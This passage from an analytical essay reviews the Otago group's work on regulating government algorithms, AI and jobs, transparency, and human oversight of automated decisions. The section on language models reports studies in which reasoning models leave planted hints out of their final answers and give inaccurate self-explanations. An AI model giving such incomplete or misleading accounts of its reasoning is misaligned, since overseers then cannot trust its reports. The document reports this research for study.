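The 2018 article proposed a mainly advisory body, but a year later the group preferred a "relatively hard-edged" regulator. An agency that wanted to use a new algorithm, or to use an existing one for a new purpose, would first review it internally and send the regulator a report, including a figure for the algorithm's accuracy. The regulator could approve the project, demand more information, set conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission. It would also keep a register of algorithms, receive regular reports on how they were working and publish an annual report.

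For the internal review, the study pointed to a questionnaire on privacy, human rights and ethics that the Ministry of Social Development had created with the philosopher Tim Dare. Dare is on the Centre's steering committee and had commented on drafts of the study, so the endorsement was not entirely independent. But the study also warned that nobody outside the ministry had yet reviewed the questionnaire's results.

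They did not want to leave enforcement to the people affected, because many would not know that an algorithm was involved or could not afford to challenge it. Also, someone who sees only their own case cannot tell whether a tool disadvantages a whole group.

The authors also answered two objections to a new regulator. The legal scholar Chris Reed had argued that it is too early to regulate AI when its risks are unknown, but they replied that the risks of predictive tools in government were known well enough. A committee of the House of Lords had preferred to rely on existing regulators. The authors argued that in New Zealand this would send each agency to several offices, none of which clearly had the expertise to test an algorithm. They were open to giving the job to an existing body if it got the necessary money and staff.

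The police form shows a gap in the proposal. By the authors' definition, the form is not a predictive model, because nobody trained it on data by automated means. A regulator of predictive algorithms might have had no say over the boot camps. The authors saw this problem and suggested that some rules should depend on the possible harm rather than the technology, but they still described a register of predictive algorithms.

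### Forecasts about jobs

In a 2019 seminar called "Why Work?", listed on the Centre's publications page, Maclaurin contrasted fears of mass job losses with Bertrand Russell's view that people work far too much. He also spoke to MPs and to a select committee about AI and jobs that year.

In the same year he co-wrote *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*, the report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, with Walsh, Levy, Bell, Elliott, Mareels and Wood. He represented New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, on the expert group. The academy drew on the report in its summary for New Zealand readers, *Artificial intelligence Aotearoa*. *Artificial intelligence Aotearoa* forecasts disruption and inequality but describes the changes as hard to predict, and it stresses that society can choose where to use AI.

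The second half of the Law Foundation project took a similar approach. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand*, Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin (2021) declined to estimate how many jobs would disappear. They suspected that mass unemployment was unlikely because being out of work is so hard on people that most would take insecure, low-value jobs instead.

They asked the government to prepare for a mixture of three scenarios. In the first, AI makes workers more productive and perhaps better paid. In the second, AI replaces workers, but New Zealanders own the technology. In the third, AI replaces workers and the profits go to large foreign companies that are hard to tax. For the third case, they suggested that the country's sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in such companies, or that the state could start competitors, as it had set up Kiwibank to compete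 with foreign-owned banks.

They also proposed shortening the working week, either to four days or to school hours, according to TVNZ. They argued that people in many jobs get nearly as much done in fewer hours. But nurses and bus drivers do not, so the government would have to subsidise their employers.

Five years later, their refusal to give a number still looks sensible. The Spinoff's *Which jobs are most at risk from the irresistible rise of artificial intelligence*, a June 2026 article that returns to the study, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI has caused other job losses. In 2019 he expected AI to replace most existing jobs, but by May 2026 he thought he had overestimated the effect. Altman sells the technology, so his opinion is weak evidence about employment. But if companies misreport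 why they lay people off, counting the jobs lost to AI is as hard as the Otago authors expected.

They predicted that displaced workers would end up in worse jobs, so a low unemployment rate would not prove them right. Pay and job security are better tests. The study also said that most AI had "very limited autonomy", which fits the systems of 2021 better than those of 2026.

### Government policy since 2020

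The government chose a voluntary scheme, the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, under which agencies that sign make six commitments. It launched the charter in 2020 after circulating several drafts to agencies and the public. James Shaw, the statistics minister, said the aim was to give people confidence that agencies were using data "safely and effectively", according to Research Professional News' *Agencies commit to measures for safe and effective data use in research and policymaking*. Inland Revenue's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* records that the tax department adopted the charter that July.

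The Charter came a year after the Otago group asked for a regulator, but it did not create one. Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026), in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, judged it sound in principle but short on specifics and enforcement. Officials later supplied some of the detail in a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's likely effects. By March 2026 no agency had published a completed assessment.

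Cabinet has since settled on an approach that Digital.govt.nz's *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework* describes as light-touch, proportionate and risk-based. The business ministry's *New Zealand's AI Strategy* (MBIE, July 2025) is mainly about getting companies to use AI, and its guidance on responsible use is voluntary. The strategy deliberately favours adopting AI over developing the underlying models. That may be realistic for a small economy, but it makes the 2021 study's third scenario more likely, because some of the profits will go to the foreign companies that own the models.

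In May 2026 the Ministry for Regulation published advice for regulators that want to use AI themselves. The ministry's *Responsible AI in action* still lists the Charter among the frameworks that apply.

Around the same time, Parliament made it easier to automate welfare decisions. A law passed under urgency after the 2026 Budget lets the Ministry of Social Development approve automated systems to make "any decision" under specified provisions, with "appropriate safeguards". The Otago Daily Times' *AI needs scrutiny* (2026) called it high-handed to rush through such a broad power over beneficiaries. In 2018 the Otago group had presumed that a person always had the final say over such decisions. Their 2019 study said that an agency might need this kind of permission, but should ask for it only if the tool was better than a person. The new law grants a general power, which does not show that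 any particular tool meets that condition.

### Voluntary rules or a regulator

The best argument for voluntary rules is that, even without a regulator, government agencies must already obey the Privacy Act, the Human Rights Act, the Bill of Rights Act and the Official Information Act, whatever software they use. Voluntary rules are also easier to change. While drafting the Charter, officials identified only one country, France, that had put algorithmic transparency into law, and Buddle Findlay's *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms* reports that French agencies were struggling to apply the law to their existing systems.

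Knott now seems closer to this view than he was in 2019. He and his co-authors argue that the right basic laws for government AI are already in place, and that the main opportunity is to combine the overlapping guidance into one manual.

But the missing assessments are good evidence for the other side. Agencies had a charter and a toolkit, yet the public could not read a single finished assessment. A law requiring agencies to publish them would be cheaper than a regulator with a veto, and might achieve much of what the Otago group wanted. Somebody independent would still have to check the figures, or the result would be a longer version of the list that Maclaurin criticised in 2018.

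According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Labour unveils AI action plan*, the Labour Party's plan for the 2026 election promised an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, funded from existing resources, to coordinate policy, develop standards and set expectations for what agencies buy. The office would be closer to the advisory body in the 2018 article than to the regulator proposed in 2019, which could have told a ministry not to use an algorithm. Labour also promised a new regulator, but for online safety.

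## Arguments about transparency and human oversight of algorithms

The Otago group's advice to government raised the philosophical questions of how much explanation people should demand of an algorithm and whether a person can supervise one. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan wrote a paper on each, with funding from the same Law Foundation project.

### The double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (online 2018, print 2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued that critics often ask algorithms for explanations no person could give. One of its main examples is a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which thought nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. In fields such as law, medicine and finance, the committee wanted regulators to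 be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate. Nobody asks the judges, doctors and bank managers who already make decisions in these fields to describe what went on in their brains.

A loan officer who refuses an applicant may sincerely believe that the reason was low income, yet leave out what made the difference. A researcher quoted in the paper says that much depends on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant, so a well-dressed young person has a better chance than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke".

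The paper supports this with research on judgement. A 2018 review found that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, although the great majority of both try hard to be impartial. Other studies show that people give recent events too much weight, see correlations that do not exist and cannot handle more than three or four relationships at once. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies.

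Some of this evidence is less relevant than the rest. The photocopier experiment is about people who accept bad reasons, and someone who overrates recent events might still report their reasoning accurately. The research on publicity is more relevant, because judges trying to ignore what they have read presumably don't know it has affected them.

Later research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues supports the authors' account of where the double standard comes from. As Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, Bonezzi's team think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

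### Explaining decisions by reasons

The four authors supported a legal right to an explanation, but disagreed with many of their colleagues about what the explanation should contain. They used Daniel Dennett's three "stances" to say why. We can explain a thing's behaviour by physics and chemistry (the physical stance), by how its parts work together (the design stance), or by ascribing beliefs, desires and reasons to it (the intentional stance). If a friend wonders why Mary stayed home on Saturday night, "she is saving for a house" is a good explanation, while an account of her neurons would be useless.

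People justify their actions by giving reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of algorithms should give similar reasons. A bank could tell a borrower it refused which factors counted most against them, or what would have changed the result, such as having $5,000 less debt. Software can find this information by feeding altered cases into the system and comparing the outputs, without anyone having to understand the system's inner workings.

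Maclaurin and his co-authors thought the standard should depend on the stakes, so parole decisions, for example, need regular independent review whether a person or a machine makes them. They rejected the argument that algorithms need stricter treatment because they affect more people, pointing out that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country. But they accepted that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

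### Replies to the argument

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard of transparency. They accept that human decisions are opaque but dispute the premise that explanations from the intentional stance are good enough, and they doubt that such explanations are always available. They had discussed the subject with Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan at Otago, and Zerilli commented on a draft.

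Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's stabilising software, which pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That description is true, but it omits the fact an engineer most needs to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

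Design can explain human behaviour too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But we know far more about how most algorithms are built than about how the brain works, and we can change an algorithm more easily. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore think we are more responsible for what algorithms do. They also hold that any decision should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, a principle they believe the Otago authors share. Since we can often make algorithms more transparent than people, they conclude that we should by default demand more transparency from algorithms.

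Their other argument concerns a neural network that sorts pictures by whether they contain a dog. Its decision may depend on a complicated arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. We could say that the network would have answered differently if one pixel had been blue, but this doesn't identify a belief or reason we can sensibly ascribe to it. Simpler models can approximate what the network does, but we may be unable to tell whether the approximation is faithful.

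The plane crash is a good counterexample to the claim that reasons are always enough. It is a weaker objection to a more modest version of the Otago view, in which the explanation depends on who needs it. A crash investigator needs to know about the design, while a refused borrower mostly needs to know what counted against them and whether it was true. The dog example is also less worrying for loans, because people understand inputs like income and debt, but it becomes more worrying if the bank's system combines hundreds of them.

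Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly uniform and familiar. AI systems vary much more and change quickly, so their hidden processes could produce new forms of discrimination or even, if writers such as Nick Bostrom are right, a catastrophe. Hill adds that plausible reasons for a system's decisions could make matters worse by disguising what it is really doing. The argument seems right about new systems, but weaker for a simple scoring tool that an agency has used and checked for twenty years.

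The work discussed so far mainly concerns algorithms that are hard to understand. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, discuss algorithms that organisations keep secret on purpose. A bank may say that disclosure would help applicants cheat or give away trade secrets. This may be true, but secrecy can also hide bias or shoddy work. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates, which an organisation can disclose without either risk. If the errors fall mainly on one group, or mostly in one direction, there would be a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. The comparison with human psychology does not justify this kind of secrecy, because the bank could explain its rules and has chosen not to.

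### Language models and their reasons

In 2018 it was hard to get anything like a reason from a neural network. Language models now produce reasons fluently on request, so it matters more whether those reasons are accurate.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before giving an answer. The researchers planted misleading hints in the questions and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of these, the working acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8 per cent, neither did. Someone who saw only the final answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of the cases.

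Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested the kind of explanation that tells a refused borrower what to change. They asked language models to alter a case so that the models would decide it differently. The models usually succeeded, but changed much more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they typically changed too little. A borrower who relied on such an explanation might pay off $5,000 of debt and be refused again.

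*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do better at this task. But one way of prompting them produced explanations that were closer to human reasoning and less faithful to the models' decisions, so an explanation can be convincing without being accurate.

These findings fit the Otago comparison rather well, because people also give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced them. They are harder to reconcile with the conclusion that such reasons "ought to satisfy" us. However, the 2018 paper recommended working out an algorithm's reasons by testing it rather than asking it. Mayne and colleagues could tell that the models' explanations were wrong because they could run the altered cases. A bank cannot test a loan officer by presenting the same applicant a hundred times in different clothes. Since we can check algorithms' explanations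 in ways we can't check a person's, we have good reason to ask more of algorithms, at least when the stakes are high.

Looking inside the model is not yet an easy alternative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations of language models' behaviour, found that tools for interpreting a model's internal workings did not help in a test on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. Günther and Kasirzadeh may be right that an explanation based on a system's design is available in principle, but a useful one can be hard to find for language models.

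### The control problem

Another common safeguard is to have a person check the algorithm's output. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) argued that people do this badly when the machine is usually right. They used "control problem" to mean the tendency of human supervisors to become complacent or rely too much on the machine. Other writers use the phrase for the problem of controlling a superintelligent AI.

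Maclaurin and his colleagues drew on decades of research into pilots, drivers and the operators of industrial plants, especially Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". A machine may be too fast or too complex for its supervisor. Nobody can follow high-frequency share trading as it happens, and if an organisation uses a machine because human judgement isn't good enough, its staff will struggle to tell which of the machine's answers are wrong. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Supervisors also come to trust a reliable machine and stop checking it, particularly when they have other work to do. Their skills fade, so they may be out of practice when they suddenly have to take over.

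The paper focuses on misplaced trust in machines. Experts are as prone to it as novices, and training does little to prevent it. People stay alert when a machine is plainly unreliable, so the greatest danger comes from machines that nearly always work well but still make serious mistakes.

A reviewer can also do harm by intervening too often. Suppose a tool decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the errors but wrongly overrules 99 of the 9,900 sound decisions. That leaves 100 − 30 + 99 = 169 errors and raises the error rate from 1 per cent to 1.69 per cent. The reviewer was wrong about only 1 per cent of the sound decisions, but there were so many that the new mistakes outnumber the corrections.

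The same reviewer would improve a less accurate tool. If the tool made 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, the reviewer would correct 300 of the errors (30 per cent) and overrule 90 of the 9,000 sound decisions (1 per cent). That would leave 790 errors. At these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the tool is wrong in more than about 3.2 per cent of cases.

This calculation weights all errors equally. An agency might reasonably prefer the 169 errors if the 30 corrections restored people's incomes and the 99 new mistakes were small overpayments. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer behaves the same with both tools, but research on complacency suggests that people catch a smaller share of errors as a tool gets better.

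### Better than human

Maclaurin and his co-authors argued that, apart from some special cases, nobody should use an algorithm for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. If it is, they thought it does not matter much whether the person supervising it simply follows it.

Zerilli and colleagues sometimes describe this threshold as "better than human" and sometimes as near-perfect reliability, which are different standards. One of the systems they describe as approaching it predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for a group of 83 legal experts. A lawyer who always followed the software would do better than the experts but would still be wrong a quarter of the time. Deferring to such a system makes sense if the alternative is a worse guess, but its errors can still do harm, and a system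 that is better on average may be worse for some groups of people.

The rule that high-stakes tools must be significantly better than people also complicates the argument about double standards. The 2018 paper accepted that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified once they were much more accurate and fairer than people, and many of the tools that pass will come close to that. Maclaurin and his co-authors could reply that they meant accuracy and bias, and that a tool can be much more accurate than a person without being any easier to explain.

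The main special case is a tool that is obviously imperfect but draws on information its user lacks, such as one that estimates the risk of reoffending from a large database. A judge who knows the tool's limits may stay alert and treat it like an expert witness. Maclaurin and his co-authors still advised great caution, because the judge may be tired and because the tool may gradually improve until people stop questioning it.

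### Dividing the work

Maclaurin and his co-authors favour splitting a decision into parts and giving each part to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. At a border, an electronic gate can check passports while officers handle matters that need judgement. The officers should not have to watch the gate, or the original problem returns. For this reason the machine must be very reliable at its part, and the person's part must be substantial enough to keep them engaged. Where both are about equally good at a task, it can pass back and forth between them, which also keeps the person in practice.

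Their case study was the claims system at the injury insurer ACC, which the group's 2019 government report also discussed. ACC accepts about 96 per cent of the roughly two million claims it receives each year. The software can accept a claim or pass it to staff but cannot decline one. The authors admired this feature because it makes a potentially high-stakes decision low-stakes, at least for the claimant.

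This design prevents a machine from wrongly refusing someone. The machine may still influence refusals, though, since staff who receive a claim can infer that the software did not accept it. The authors suggested that in many cases people should perhaps not know a machine's outputs at all, but that would be difficult here because the software decides which claims staff see.

Some ways of organising human review seem to help. Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that participants in an experiment relied less blindly on an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, though the results were not conclusive, according to a later review. Zerilli and colleagues also saw promise in "catch trials", in which an organisation deliberately inserts errors to keep reviewers alert, but they wanted more research first. Adding reviewers looks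 less useful, since people tend to make less effort when they share a monitoring task.

Much of this evidence comes from aviation, driving and industrial control. A benefits officer with an hour to read a file is better placed than a pilot with a few seconds to react, so the results may not fully apply to office work. But there are signs of the same problem in offices. The paper cites Virginia Eubanks, who reported that child welfare workers in Pennsylvania were tempted to change their own risk estimates to match a computer model's. The Otago group was right to warn in its 2019 government report against relying on a reviewer's signature, but the experiment on accountability suggests that agencies can make review more than a formality.

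### *A Citizen's Guide* and catastrophic risk

The four authors also wrote a short introduction to AI ethics and policy for general readers, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Press, 2021), with John Danaher, Joy Liddicoat and Merel Noorman. According to the publisher's description on PhilPeople, it considers how AI may affect people in roles such as customer, tenant, patient, prison inmate and voter. Maclaurin's University of Otago profile lists a review of the book in Forbes, and a discussion and excerpt in Engadget.

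Maclaurin's published work on AI is mostly about government decisions and jobs. The Centre's list of publications and talks on the University of Otago site includes a 2017 opinion piece by Knott, "Should we be worried about progress in AI?", a reply to an article by Michael Winikoff on belief in superintelligence. The list includes nothing by Maclaurin specifically on superintelligence or catastrophic risk, so it does not show what he thinks about either.
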